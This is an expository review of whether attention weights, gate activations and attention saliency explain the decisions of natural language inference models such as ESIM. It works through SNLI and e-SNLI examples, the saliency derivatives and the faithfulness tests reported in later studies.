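# Attention Alignments and Gate Activations as Explanations of Natural Language Inference Models

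## What do these models compute, and what would explain their decisions?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling the relation between a premise, which is assumed to be true, and a second sentence, the hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the two cannot both be true, and *neutral* if the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Neural networks became good at this task in the second half of the 2010s, but they output a label without reasons. To find reasons, researchers looked at attention weights, which link words in one sentence to words in the other, and gate values, which control what a network stores as it processes a sentence. The networks compute both on the way to the label, and both are easy to plot as heat maps or curves over the words. These plots look like explanations, but people have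 argued for years about whether they actually explain the networks' decisions.

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, supplied a handy example. Their premise is "A kid is playing in the garden", and they paired it with three hypotheses:

- "A kid is taking a nap in the garden" (contradiction)
- "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family" (neutral)
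- "A kid is having fun in the garden" (entailment)

At least two of these labels do not follow from strict logic, because one kid can nap while another plays, and a child can play without having fun. The labels make sense only given how people produced the data.

### Where the labels and the highlighted words come from

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions as hypotheses: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise. The labels are balanced because workers wrote one hypothesis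 of each kind for every premise.

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same thing. A report that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts a report that a boat sank in the Atlantic only if both are about the same boat. In SNLI, both sentences describe the same imagined photograph, so the napping kid is the playing kid, and she cannot do both. The instructions also told workers to draw on "what you know about the world", which is why having fun can follow from playing.

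People do not always agree on the label. Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to label about a tenth of the pairs, and the "gold" label was the one chosen by at least three of the five people, including the writer. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no gold label. Agreement was weakest on neutral, with a Fleiss' kappa (which measures agreement beyond chance) of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for contradiction. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling costumed woman holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes her as a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment, and one chose contradiction.

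SNLI records which label people chose but not why. In 2018, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues added explanations in *e-SNLI*. Annotators saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then wrote an explanatory sentence that had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words. *e-SNLI* has one explanation for every training pair and three for every validation and test pair.

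The highlighting rules differed by label, which affects any comparison between a model's heat map and the human highlights. For an entailment pair, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise. For a contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For a neutral pair, they could mark words only in the hypothesis. They were also told to focus on the non-obvious elements and skip wording that the hypothesis merely repeats. So for the neutral garden pair, an annotator could mark "her family" but not "playing". Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations by hand and found an error rate of about 10% overall and almost 20% on entailment pairs, where annotators often gave only one of several reasons. Because annotators already had the label, the highlights show how people justify a given answer and contain no information about any model.

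### Hidden states and gates

Most of the NLI models that produced the early attention maps use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sentence one word at a time. The network receives each word as an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that is the same in every context. It also keeps a memory cell, another list of numbers, which it updates at every word.

Gates control the updates. A gate is a vector with one value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. The network recomputes it at every word from that word's embedding and the network's previous output. The input gate sets how much new content enters the memory. The forget gate sets how much old content remains, where 0 erases an entry and 1 keeps all of it. The output gate sets how much of the memory appears in the network's output at that word, which is called the hidden state.

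NLI models commonly use a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their hidden states at each word. The joined state at "garden" therefore also contains some information about "kid" and "playing". This is easy to forget when reading a heat map, which labels a value "garden" even though the value belongs to a vector that depends on the whole sentence.

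### ESIM, step by step

Most of the interpretive work analyses the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), which Chen, Ling and colleagues introduced in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016). ESIM labelled 88.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, more than any earlier model, and Ghaeini and colleagues noted in 2018 that many of the top performers were variants of it.

ESIM first encodes the premise and the hypothesis independently. A BiLSTM turns the *n* words of the premise into hidden states u_1 to u_n, and the *m* words of the hypothesis into hidden states v_1 to v_m.

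Next the model computes an alignment score for every pair of a premise word *i* and a hypothesis word *j*:

e_ij = u_i · v_j

This is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. The garden premise has seven words and the napping hypothesis has nine, so there are 63 scores.

A softmax then turns scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. ESIM applies it twice to the same scores, once in each direction:

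α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik), where *k* runs over the hypothesis words, and ũ_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

β_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_kj), where *k* runs over the premise words, and ṽ_j = Σ_i β_ij u_i

The vector ũ_i is an average of the hypothesis states, weighted by how well each matches premise word *i*. It serves as that word's counterpart in the hypothesis. Likewise, ṽ_j is a weighted average of the premise states and serves as the counterpart of hypothesis word *j*.

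The softmax turns a single attention score into two different weights, one for each word in the pair. Suppose, ignoring all other words, that "playing" scores 2 with "nap" and 1 with the hypothesis's "kid", while the premise's "kid" also scores 2 with "nap". Then "playing" puts 73% of its weight on "nap", but "nap" splits its weight evenly between "playing" and the premise's "kid". The same link is 0.73 in one heat map and 0.50 in the other, so interpreting the figure requires knowing which map it shows.

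The other consequence is that a word's weights over the other sentence add up to one even when nothing there matches it. The premise contains nothing that corresponds to "family" in the neutral hypothesis, but the map will still show "family" aligned with something. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so a row of weights cannot distinguish a good match from the least bad one.

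After the alignment comes a comparison. For each premise word ESIM strings four vectors together:

[u_i ; ũ_i ; u_i − ũ_i ; u_i ⊙ ũ_i]

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The difference is close to zero where a word and its counterpart have similar states. Chen and colleagues hoped that the difference and the product would help the model detect relations such as contradiction. The hypothesis words get comparison vectors of the same form. In the published version, each comparison vector has 2,400 entries, and a small layer compresses it to 300.

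A second BiLSTM, often called the inference LSTM, then runs over the compressed comparison vectors of each sentence. It has its own gates and hidden states, so studies of ESIM's gates have two sets of curves to examine. For each sentence, the model takes the average and the maximum of these hidden states over all positions (the pooling step). It joins the four resulting vectors and passes them to a classifier with one hidden layer, and a final softmax gives a probability for each label. Training adjusts everything at once, from the embeddings to the classifier, with the correct label as the only target, so nothing in it rewards attention weights that make sense to a person.

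An alignment score can affect the label only through ũ and ṽ. But u_i and v_j also enter the comparison vectors directly, so the later layers would still receive both sentences if all the attention weights were equal. Chen and colleagues retrained ESIM with parts removed or replaced. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.2% without the weights that premise words spread over the hypothesis, and to 86.5% without the weights in the other direction. Replacing the first BiLSTM with a plain feedforward network lowered it slightly more, to 86.3%. A retrained network can learn to make up for a missing part, so these results are weak evidence of how much the intact ESIM depends on its attention. They do suggest that the attention map shows only one of several ways the sentences affect the label.

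### A grid of weights or a single row

The word "attention" covers two rather different computations in this literature, and arguments about one often get carried over to the other without comment.

ESIM computes a grid of scores, one for every word pair. The idea comes from *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, in which Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) argued that matching small pieces of the two sentences is often enough. In their example, Bob is in his room and cannot sleep because of the thunder and lightning outside. Without representing that whole sentence, a model can determine that "Bob is awake" follows by aligning "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake", and that "It is sunny outside" does not fit by aligning "sunny" with "thunder and lightning".

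Their model has no LSTM. It passes each embedding through a small network, takes dot products to get the scores e_ij, applies the same two softmaxes, compares each word with its blended counterpart, and sums the comparisons before classifying. It reached 86.3% on SNLI with about 382,000 parameters, compared with ESIM's 4.3 million. The basic version ignores word order, which leads to errors. For example, it classified a premise in which horses pull a carriage with a dog aboard as entailing that horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog. But its weights are easier to interpret, because the embeddings contain no context from the rest of the sentence and a weight on "garden" therefore applies only to that word.

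The alternative is a single row of weights over the premise, computed from one vector that represents the whole hypothesis. *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel et al., 2015) tests both designs. In the simpler one, an LSTM processes the premise, a second LSTM continues through the hypothesis, and the last hidden state determines one weight for each premise word. In the other, the model computes a new row of weights at every hypothesis word, forming a grid. The grid model did better on SNLI, at 83.5% against 82.3%. Rocktäschel et al. also found that the weights in the single row became more uniform on longer premises, and suspected that one vector doesn't hold enough information when several words matter.

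The single row is the design behind the best-known attack on attention as explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, wrote it as

α = softmax(φ(h, Q))

where h holds the hidden states of the premise, Q is the vector for the hypothesis, and φ is a function that scores each state against Q. The classifier then works from the weighted sum of the premise states. Jain and Wallace expressly left out models that attend in both directions, and they named the one by Parikh and colleagues among them.

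For the garden premise and the napping hypothesis, a single row has seven weights, all on premise words, while a grid has 63 scores. The row therefore cannot highlight "nap", the word that a person would point to first. At best it can highlight "playing". For neutral pairs, the row and the human highlights cannot overlap at all, because the row covers only the premise and the e-SNLI annotators could highlight only the hypothesis.

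The two designs also use the weights differently. In Jain and Wallace's set-up, the premise reaches the classifier only through the weighted sum, whereas in ESIM, as described above, it also gets there directly. Jain and Wallace's row of weights might therefore influence the label more than ESIM's grid does, and it is not obvious that a result about either design, good or bad, transfers to the other.

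### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

One of these maps can look right without showing how the model reached its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work tended to blur. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision.

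An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to the model's computation. In one SNLI pair, the premise has a man inspecting a uniform, the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the label is contradiction. A person would say that nobody inspects a uniform while asleep, so a heat map linking "inspects" to "sleeping" would satisfy almost everyone. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that "sleeping" goes with contradiction throughout SNLI, almost regardless of the premise. If a model has learned that shortcut and predicts the label from that word alone, the map is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight only "sleeping" and nothing in the premise, and most people would take it for a malfunction.

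Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also thought it pointless to ask for perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs. They thought it useful to ask instead how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

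Recent measurements support distinguishing how well an explanation matches human annotations from how well it accounts for the model's answer. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three language models on e-SNLI pairs, selecting the fifth of each input that an explanation method ranked highest. It measured how much this selection overlapped with the annotators' highlights and how often it preserved the model's answer better than random selections of the same size. The two measures showed almost no correlation (below 0.04 in size for every model). With around 400 pairs per model, the study could have missed a weak link but is unlikely to have missed a strong one. *Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) reports a similar result for one small transformer. The model's attention weights matched the annotators' words about as well as a more exact measure of each word's contribution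 did, but they accounted for the model's answer less well.

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility to faithfulness and plausibility as a criterion for explanations. An explanation has utility if it helps its user do something, such as decide when to trust the model. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation can instead harm users by leading them to trust the model more than they should.

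### The claim under test

Many papers assumed without saying so that words with high attention weights are "responsible for model outputs", as Jain and Wallace put it. A similar assumption about gates is that a word mattered to the output if the gates were strongly active at it. Chen and colleagues relied on both assumptions when they discussed ESIM and its variants. They took large input-gate values to mean that parts of a sentence were important to the final decision, and for one sentence pair they concluded that "sitting" and "down" had played no important role in ESIM's answer. Ghaeini and colleagues likewise held that strong gate activity and high saliency (the sensitivity of the label's score to the gates) at "with her family" explained the model's choice of neutral.

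A heat map accurately shows the attention weights the model computed. Whether the size of a weight reflects its influence on the label is disputed, because several layers of further computation lie between the weights and the label. Rocktäschel and colleagues, who published some of the first attention maps for NLI in 2015, warned that such maps should be interpreted with care, because the last hidden state of the hypothesis also feeds the classifier and the model need not rely on attention alone.

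The claim has testable consequences. If heavily weighted words are responsible for the label, then erasing them from the input should change the output more than erasing lightly weighted words does. Moving the weight to other words should also change the output, and the weights should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that calling any mechanism "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs verification. They listed the paper by Ghaeini and colleagues among those that treat attention as inherently interpretable, which is a little harsh, since Ghaeini and colleagues had complained that plain attention maps reveal little about the decision.

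Transformers have since replaced ESIM and similar recurrent models. A transformer has no recurrent layers, and hence no LSTM gates. It has many layers of attention, each with several sets of weights, and for NLI it usually reads the premise and hypothesis as one joined text. The experiments on recurrent models are dated in that sense, but they are still useful for two reasons. First, ESIM has a single set of alignment scores in a known place, which makes it much easier to trace how a score affects the label than in a model with dozens of layers. Second, people still treat attention weights as explanations, an inference those experiments tested. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that early work on transformers again did this, before researchers accepted that they had to intervene on the model to find out what drives it. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) says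 that attention is still commonly interpreted as showing a model's reasoning, and that visualisation tools reinforce this habit.

Researchers also still use the old test data. *Lost in Inference* (2024) used SNLI to evaluate large language models, and Basu and Chakraborty included e-SNLI when they tested attention as an explanation in seven such models. Practical systems still show attention scores to their users. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case and presents its attention scores for the sentences in the case as explanations. The paper cites the dispute that Jain and Wallace started, agrees with the defenders of attention, and checks the scores by removing the top-ranked sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

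## What does a map of word alignments show, and what does it leave out?

Researchers interpreted the first attention maps for NLI confidently. Rocktäschel and colleagues presented theirs as evidence that their model reasons over pairs of words and phrases. For each version of the model, they drew ten random sentence pairs from SNLI's validation set and chose by hand which ones to print.

In one published example, the premise mentions a pink coat and a yellow toy, and the hypothesis contradicts it with the word "blue". The model with a single row of weights attended to "pink" and not to "yellow". Rocktäschel and colleagues called this contextual understanding, presumably because a model that only detected colour words would have been as likely to attend to "yellow".

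The model with a grid of weights linked "garbage can" with "trashcan" and put little weight on a clause about a rope that had no bearing on the label. It also linked "kids" with both "boy" and "girl", "mother" with "adult", and "snow" with "outside". Rocktäschel and colleagues attributed the links for "mother" and "snow" to deeper semantics or common-sense knowledge. A simpler explanation for the "snow" link is that "snow" and "outside" often appear in the same captions, so a model could give them similar vectors without inferring one from the other.

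Rocktäschel and colleagues also included an example where the alignment failed. When the two sentences were unrelated, the attention weights concentrated on function words, and they suspected that the label then came mostly from the last hidden state. On that reading, the map for that pair did not explain the label.

Parikh and colleagues went further and built a model around alignment. Ghaeini and colleagues cite this paper as earlier work that visualised attention, but it contains only a diagram of the method, with no heat map from a trained model. Parikh and colleagues argue for their approach using the example of Bob and the thunderstorm. The model first has to align phrases such as "cannot sleep" and "awake", and then determine whether they agree. A separate network handles the second step.

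Parikh and colleagues list an error on a pair where the second step, comparing the aligned words, matters most. The premise is "A woman closes her eyes as she plays her cello" and the hypothesis is "The woman has her eyes open". Both versions of their model answered entailment, as did two rival models. Parikh and colleagues described this as typical of a group of errors where the model misses the one critical word that separates the sentences. A person would align "eyes" with "eyes" and "closes" with "open". A model could make the same alignments and still get the label wrong, because they don't settle whether "closes" and "open" agree.

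### One map, three labels

Ghaeini and colleagues studied this gap by training two versions of ESIM on SNLI, one with 50 dimensions (ESIM-50) and one with 300 (ESIM-300). They gave ESIM-50 the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with each of the three hypotheses from the previous section, in which the kid takes a nap, has fun with her family, or just has fun. ESIM-50 correctly labelled the three pairs as contradiction, neutral and entailment, but its three attention maps were "fairly similar despite the completely different decisions".

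That is a judgement by eye, and the choice of sentences favoured it. All three hypotheses repeat "A kid is" and "in the garden" from the premise, so most of each map covers these repeated words. The labels depend on the few words that differ, so a reader who wants an explanation would look at those. But the cells for those words don't help much either. "Playing" needs a counterpart in every hypothesis, and the obvious ones are "taking a nap" in one and "having fun" in the others.

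Similar maps can go with different labels because of how ESIM uses the alignment weights. Suppose ESIM aligns "playing" with "nap" at a weight of 80% in one pair, and with "fun" at 80% in another. The two cells have the same shade in the heat maps, but the vector that ESIM builds as the counterpart of "playing" is mostly the hidden state of "nap" in the first pair and mostly the hidden state of "fun" in the second. ESIM then compares "playing" with that counterpart and passes the result to the later layers. The heat map shows how much each hidden state contributed to the counterpart, but omits the hidden states themselves and everything that happens to them afterwards.

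A second argument doesn't rely on visual judgment. The premise "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family" entails the hypothesis "A kid is having fun in the garden". If the two sentences are swapped, the label becomes neutral, because a kid can have fun without her family. ESIM encodes both sentences with the same BiLSTM, and a dot product is the same in either order, so the swap leaves every alignment score unchanged and only makes the map's rows and columns trade places. No rule can get both labels right from the scores alone, without information about which sentence is the premise. ESIM's classifier has that information because it receives the premise and hypothesis summaries in fixed positions.

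The map shows which words the model compared, but not what the model concluded from the comparison. It can still expose some mistakes, such as a model comparing "playing" with "garden" and never with "nap".

*Attention Boosted Sequential Inference Model* (2018) presents a variant of ESIM and prints alignment maps from both models for one SNLI premise, about a woman with "a very big grin", paired with three hypotheses. The stated purpose is to understand how the models judge the relation between two sentences. The paper concludes that the new model puts more weight on each key word pair, such as "happy" and "grin". That stronger link may well be useful, but it would be just as appropriate if the hypothesis were that the woman is *not* happy, so it doesn't show how the model judges the relation.

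### Attention saliency

Ghaeini and colleagues wanted to visualize how the alignment affects the decision. They borrowed saliency from computer vision, where researchers use derivatives to find the parts of an image that support a class. Although others had already applied it to the words of a text, they applied it to the alignment scores inside the model.

Let S(y) be the score that the model gives to the label it chose. The attention saliency of premise word *i* and hypothesis word *j* is

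|∂S(y) / ∂e_ij|

The derivative measures how fast the label's score would change if that alignment score changed slightly while everything else, including the words and their hidden states, stayed fixed. A large value means the label is sensitive to how strongly the model aligns those two words.

The saliency maps for the three garden pairs looked clearly different from one another:

- For the contradiction, the most salient alignments were those between "is playing" and "taking a nap", along with those for "in the garden".
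- For the neutral pair, the most salient alignment was between "kid" and "her family".
- For the entailment, it was between "kid is playing" and "is having fun".

Most of this fits what a person would say. The exception is the phrase "in the garden" in the contradiction pair. It is the same in both sentences, so it gives nobody a reason to choose contradiction. An explanation made up afterwards, such as that the kid has to be in the same place for the nap and the playing to conflict, is weak support for a method.

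The other experiment compared ESIM-50 and ESIM-300 on the hypothesis "A man ordered a book", with either "John ordered a book from amazon" or "Mary ordered a book from amazon" as the premise. ESIM-300 predicted entailment for John and contradiction for Mary, which is correct under SNLI's convention that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. ESIM-50 predicted neutral for both, failing to connect the names to "man".

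The attention maps of the two models looked much alike. ESIM-300 did not seem to have learned very different similarities from ESIM-50 for "John" and "man" or for "Mary" and "man". The saliency maps differed. The most salient alignments involved "ordered" in ESIM-50, but were between the names and "man" in ESIM-300. Ghaeini and colleagues concluded that both models compute similar alignments for the crucial words but that only the larger model uses them properly.

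If that is right, ESIM-50's error arises in the layers after the alignment, so improving the alignment would not fix it. This would be a more useful diagnosis than the attention map could give.

### What the derivative is made of

Working out the derivative for ESIM by hand shows why saliency contains more information than the attention weights and where saliency fails.

As before, α_ij and β_ij are the two attention weights for premise word *i* and hypothesis word *j*, and ũ_i and ṽ_j are those words' blended counterparts.

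Changing e_ij changes the α weights of premise word *i* and the β weights of hypothesis word *j*, and no others. So it can affect the label only through ũ_i and ṽ_j. For the α weights, the derivative of the softmax is

∂α_ik / ∂e_ij = α_ik (1[k = j] − α_ij)

where 1[k = j] equals 1 if *k* and *j* are the same word and 0 otherwise. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others in the row. Researchers still need this identity for current models: *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses it to trace where a single attention weight comes from.

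Since ũ_i is the sum of α_ik v_k over the hypothesis words *k*, it follows that

∂ũ_i / ∂e_ij = α_ij v_j − α_ij Σ_k α_ik v_k = α_ij (v_j − ũ_i)

Now write g_i for the derivatives of the label's score with respect to the entries of ũ_i, and h_j for its derivatives with respect to the entries of ṽ_j. The same steps for the other direction give a matching term, and the chain rule adds the two:

∂S / ∂e_ij = α_ij (v_j − ũ_i) · g_i + β_ij (u_i − ṽ_j) · h_j

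Attention saliency is the absolute value of this sum. The α term combines the attention weight, the difference between the state of word *j* and the blend that the model already has, and g_i. The difference is small if word *j* would add nothing new. The quantity g_i contains the effect of the comparison, the inference LSTM, the pooling and the classifier on the chosen label. An ordinary attention map contains only the weight, so saliency maps can differ even when attention maps are the same.

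Saliency leaves out the direct route by which the hidden states reach ESIM's comparison vectors, because the derivative holds that route fixed. If ESIM predicted contradiction because "nap" alone is a strong hypothesis-only cue, the cue could act entirely through v_j at the position of "nap", and every alignment in the grid might have low saliency. An attention saliency map ranks alignments against one another but doesn't show whether they mattered much as a group.

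There is another consequence for reading these maps. Add up the α terms over all the hypothesis words in one row, and the result is exactly zero:

Σ_j α_ij (v_j − ũ_i) · g_i = (ũ_i − ũ_i) · g_i = 0

The weights in a row have a fixed total, so strengthening one alignment always weakens the others. If some alignments in the row support the label, others must count against it by the same total amount. Taking absolute values hides this. With only two words in the row, the two α terms are equal and opposite, so the heat map would show two equally bright cells even though one supports the label and the other counts against it.

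### How a certain alignment disappears

Suppose that a premise word has only two hypothesis words to choose from and puts weight *a* on the first and 1 − *a* on the second. Then ũ = a v_1 + (1 − a) v_2, so v_1 − ũ = (1 − a)(v_1 − v_2), and the α term for the first word becomes

a (1 − a) (v_1 − v_2) · g

The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is largest, at 0.25, when the weight is evenly split, and falls to about 0.02 at *a* = 0.98. The softmax is then nearly flat, or saturated, so a small change in the score barely changes the weight. But the effect of a small change is a poor guide to the effect of removing the alignment.

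For example, suppose that the later layers are linear in ũ and that (v_1 − v_2) · g equals 10. Moving all of the first word's weight to the second word then lowers the label's score by 10*a*.

| Weight on the first word | a(1 − a) | Derivative of the label's score | Fall in the score if the weight moves to the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.73 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
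| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 9.8 |

When the alignment weight rises from 0.50 to 0.98, the label depends on the alignment almost twice as much, but the saliency becomes less than a tenth as large. Saliency is scaled by the same factor at a weight of 0.02 as at 0.98, so low saliency can mean either that the model gave a word pair almost no weight or that it gave the pair nearly all of it.

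The same problem occurs in longer sentences. With any number of words, v_j − ũ_i equals 1 − α_ij times the difference between v_j and the weighted average of the other words, so the factor α_ij(1 − α_ij) always appears. In ESIM, a saturated alignment can still have high saliency because of the term from the other direction. For example, "playing" may put almost all its weight on "nap" while "nap" divides its weight between "playing" and "kid", so the β term can still be large. Saliency vanishes when both weights are close to one, or when one is and the label is insensitive to the other. This probably affects pairs in which each word has only one plausible counterpart, which are the alignments a person would find easiest to interpret.

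It is unclear how often this happens in ESIM, because Ghaeini and colleagues did not report how close to one the weights came. With a single competitor, a weight of 0.98 requires a gap of only 3.9 between the two scores. Each score is a plain dot product that sums 100 terms in ESIM-50 and 600 in ESIM-300, so a gap that large is plausible. Saturation probably doesn't explain the whole contrast between their two models on John and Mary, since the attention maps looked alike and similar weights would saturate to a similar degree. It could still explain why an alignment is dark in any one of the maps.

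The problem is not peculiar to attention. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes it for gradients with respect to a model's inputs: activation functions saturate quickly, and the gradient becomes flat in places that matter greatly to the prediction. The usual remedy is to use integrated gradients, a method that averages the derivative along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual values. Applied to alignment scores with zero as the starting point, it gives each score the value

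e_ij × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂e_ij (at scores *t* e) d*t*

With all scores at zero, the weights are even. In the example above, with scores of 3.9 and 0, the first word receives 4.8, which is exactly how much the label's score rises when that word's weight goes from 0.50 to 0.98, so the important alignment shows up again. But scores of 0 and −3.9 produce the same weights as 3.9 and 0, and the method would then give the whole 4.8 to the second word. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* integrates along a path of scores like this one, while *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) starts from attention weights of zero; both concern transformers.

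### How much do the examples prove?

Ghaeini and colleagues concluded that attention saliency can "effectively pinpoint" the alignments that contribute most to a prediction, but their evidence is thin. Counting the appendix, they showed maps for ten sentence pairs, all of which they wrote or picked to bring out particular behaviour. Five of the ten test counting and dates. In one, six men take a break from work in the premise and seven in the hypothesis. In another, a man ordered a book "30 hours ago" in the premise and yesterday in the hypothesis. ESIM-50 labelled all five correctly, but the researchers left analysing these maps to future work. The maps could not show whether the model had done anything like arithmetic. Changing 30 hours to 60 and checking whether the label changed would have been more informative.

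They judged the saliency maps by whether the bright cells made sense, which tests plausibility. Without a baseline, the results are hard to assess. When two short sentences contain few content words, even a map with randomly placed bright cells will sometimes highlight a word pair that a reader can explain. It would have been useful to compare the maps with those from an untrained ESIM, or to mix in random maps and show them to people who did not know which were real.

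They also ran no interventions. The napping pair has 63 alignment scores, so they could have overwritten each in turn, rerun the later layers and recorded the change in the label's score. If saliency identifies the alignments that the decision depends on, overwriting the brightest cells should change the score most. This test would also have exposed any saturated alignments, which would be dark cells that change the score a lot when overwritten.

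The saliency maps are also hard to compare with one another, because each shows derivatives of the *chosen* label's score. The three garden maps use the scores of contradiction, neutral and entailment respectively, so they could differ even if the model handled the alignments in the same way each time. The John and Mary maps have the same problem, since ESIM-50's use the score of neutral and ESIM-300's use those of entailment and contradiction. Computing all three derivatives for every pair would have separated the effect of the sentences from the effect of the label. Ghaeini and colleagues also did not specify whether S is a probability or the score before the final softmax. If it is a probability, a confident prediction shrinks every derivative in the map, for the same reason that a confident alignment does.

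The map also uses absolute values, which hide the direction of an effect. A bright cell for "kid" and "her family" means that the score of neutral is sensitive to that alignment, but the published map would look the same whether strengthening the alignment raised or lowered the score.

The gradient's direction turned out to matter in the same group's next paper, *Saliency Learning* (Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues, 2019), which kept the gradient's sign and checked it against words known to be evidence for the right answer. The tasks were detecting events in news text and filling a blank in a sentence from a children's book, and the models were small convolutional networks, so the results are not evidence about NLI. In normally trained models, the gradient was positive at between 44% and 69% of the evidence positions, depending on the dataset and the layer, compared with about 50% if the sign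 were uninformative.

Yet the models did use those words. On one of the fill-in-the-blank datasets, 48% of the evidence words had a positive gradient at the input, but deleting them cut the share of positive cases that the model found from 39.0% to 16.6%. A word's gradient was therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Part of the mismatch may come from how Ghaeini and colleagues computed the gradient's sign in that study. They added up the gradients over all the entries of a word's vector, which measures the effect of increasing every entry by the same amount, a very different change from deleting the word.

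### Later tests of attention and gradients

Larger experiments followed, though they tested a relative of attention saliency. The method usually called attention × gradient multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the label's score with respect to that *weight*, where Ghaeini and colleagues had differentiated with respect to the score before the softmax. For a single row of weights, the two are related by

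∂S / ∂e_j = α_j (∂S/∂α_j − Σ_k α_k ∂S/∂α_k)

Attention × gradient is only the term α_j ∂S/∂α_j, which does not vanish under saturation. If v_1 · g is 10 and v_2 · g is 0 in the two-word example, then at a weight of 0.98 attention × gradient gives the first word 9.8, while the derivative with respect to its score is 0.2. However, attention × gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, although the weights must add up to one. If v_1 · g were 110 and v_2 · g were 100, it would give the first word about 108, even though moving all its weight to the second word would still lower S by only 9.8. Good results for attention × gradient therefore do not automatically apply to attention saliency.

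Liu, Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022). Their models included LSTMs and convolutional networks with attention, and SNLI was one of their nine datasets. For each input, they removed the word that an explanation ranked highest by absolute value and checked whether the model's confidence in its label moved in the direction the explanation implied. They removed words in three ways (deleting them, setting their attention weight to zero, and replacing them with a mask token) and averaged the results.

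Averaged over the datasets and the non-transformer models, raw attention implied the wrong direction 31% of the time. Attention weights are never negative, so in these cases removing the most heavily weighted word made the model more confident. Random explanations were wrong 43% of the time, input × gradient 12%, integrated gradients 10%, and attention × gradient 7%. Attention × gradient also agreed better than raw attention with the measured effect of each word on the output, with a rank correlation of 0.54 against 0.41. Integrated gradients did slightly better on some other measures, such as the average loss of confidence when the top-ranked words are removed.

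Liu and colleagues also tested attention × gradient without its sign, which is directly relevant to attention saliency because that method takes absolute values. The error rate rose from 2% to 15% on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, from 3% to 7% on news topics, and from 6% to 25% on questions about images. Taking absolute values doesn't change which word ranks highest, so on the image questions, a quarter of the top-ranked inputs counted against the prediction, and an unsigned map would have shown them as supporting it. None of the three datasets is an NLI corpus, and Liu and colleagues measured the effect of single words or image regions rather than word pairs, but there is no obvious reason why alignments in ESIM would avoid the same problem.

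Two closer studies of SNLI found that attention did better than gradients. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, used the single-row BiLSTM model from Jain and Wallace's experiments. They masked the tenth of the words that a measure ranked highest, retrained the model, recomputed the ranking, masked another tenth, and so on. If a measure finds words that matter, accuracy should fall faster than when random words are masked. Recomputing the ranking accounts for redundancy. If two words carry the same information and a measure highlights one of them, the other can rank highly in the next round.

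On SNLI, attention did better in this test than the plain gradient, input × gradient or integrated gradients. But no measure was consistently best across the eight datasets and two types of model, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. They did not test attention × gradient. They also masked only premise words, because the attention covers only the premise, so the retrained models could still use cues in the hypothesis. Since each round trains a new model, the test shows which words carry information that a model of this kind can learn to use, and these may differ from the words a particular trained model used for a particular label.

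In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treated an explanation as a message between two models. They used a recurrent classifier with attention over the premise to label SNLI pairs. An explanation method then selected a few premise words, and a much simpler model predicted the classifier's label from those words and the whole hypothesis. Its predictions were correct more often when the words were selected by attention than when they were selected by erasure or by the absolute value of input × gradient. This is evidence that premise words with high attention weights are informative about the classifier's output. But the simpler model learned from examples how to interpret the words, and it could succeed by using cues that the classifier did not rely on. Treviso and Martins described success at this task as a criterion of how plausible an explanation is.

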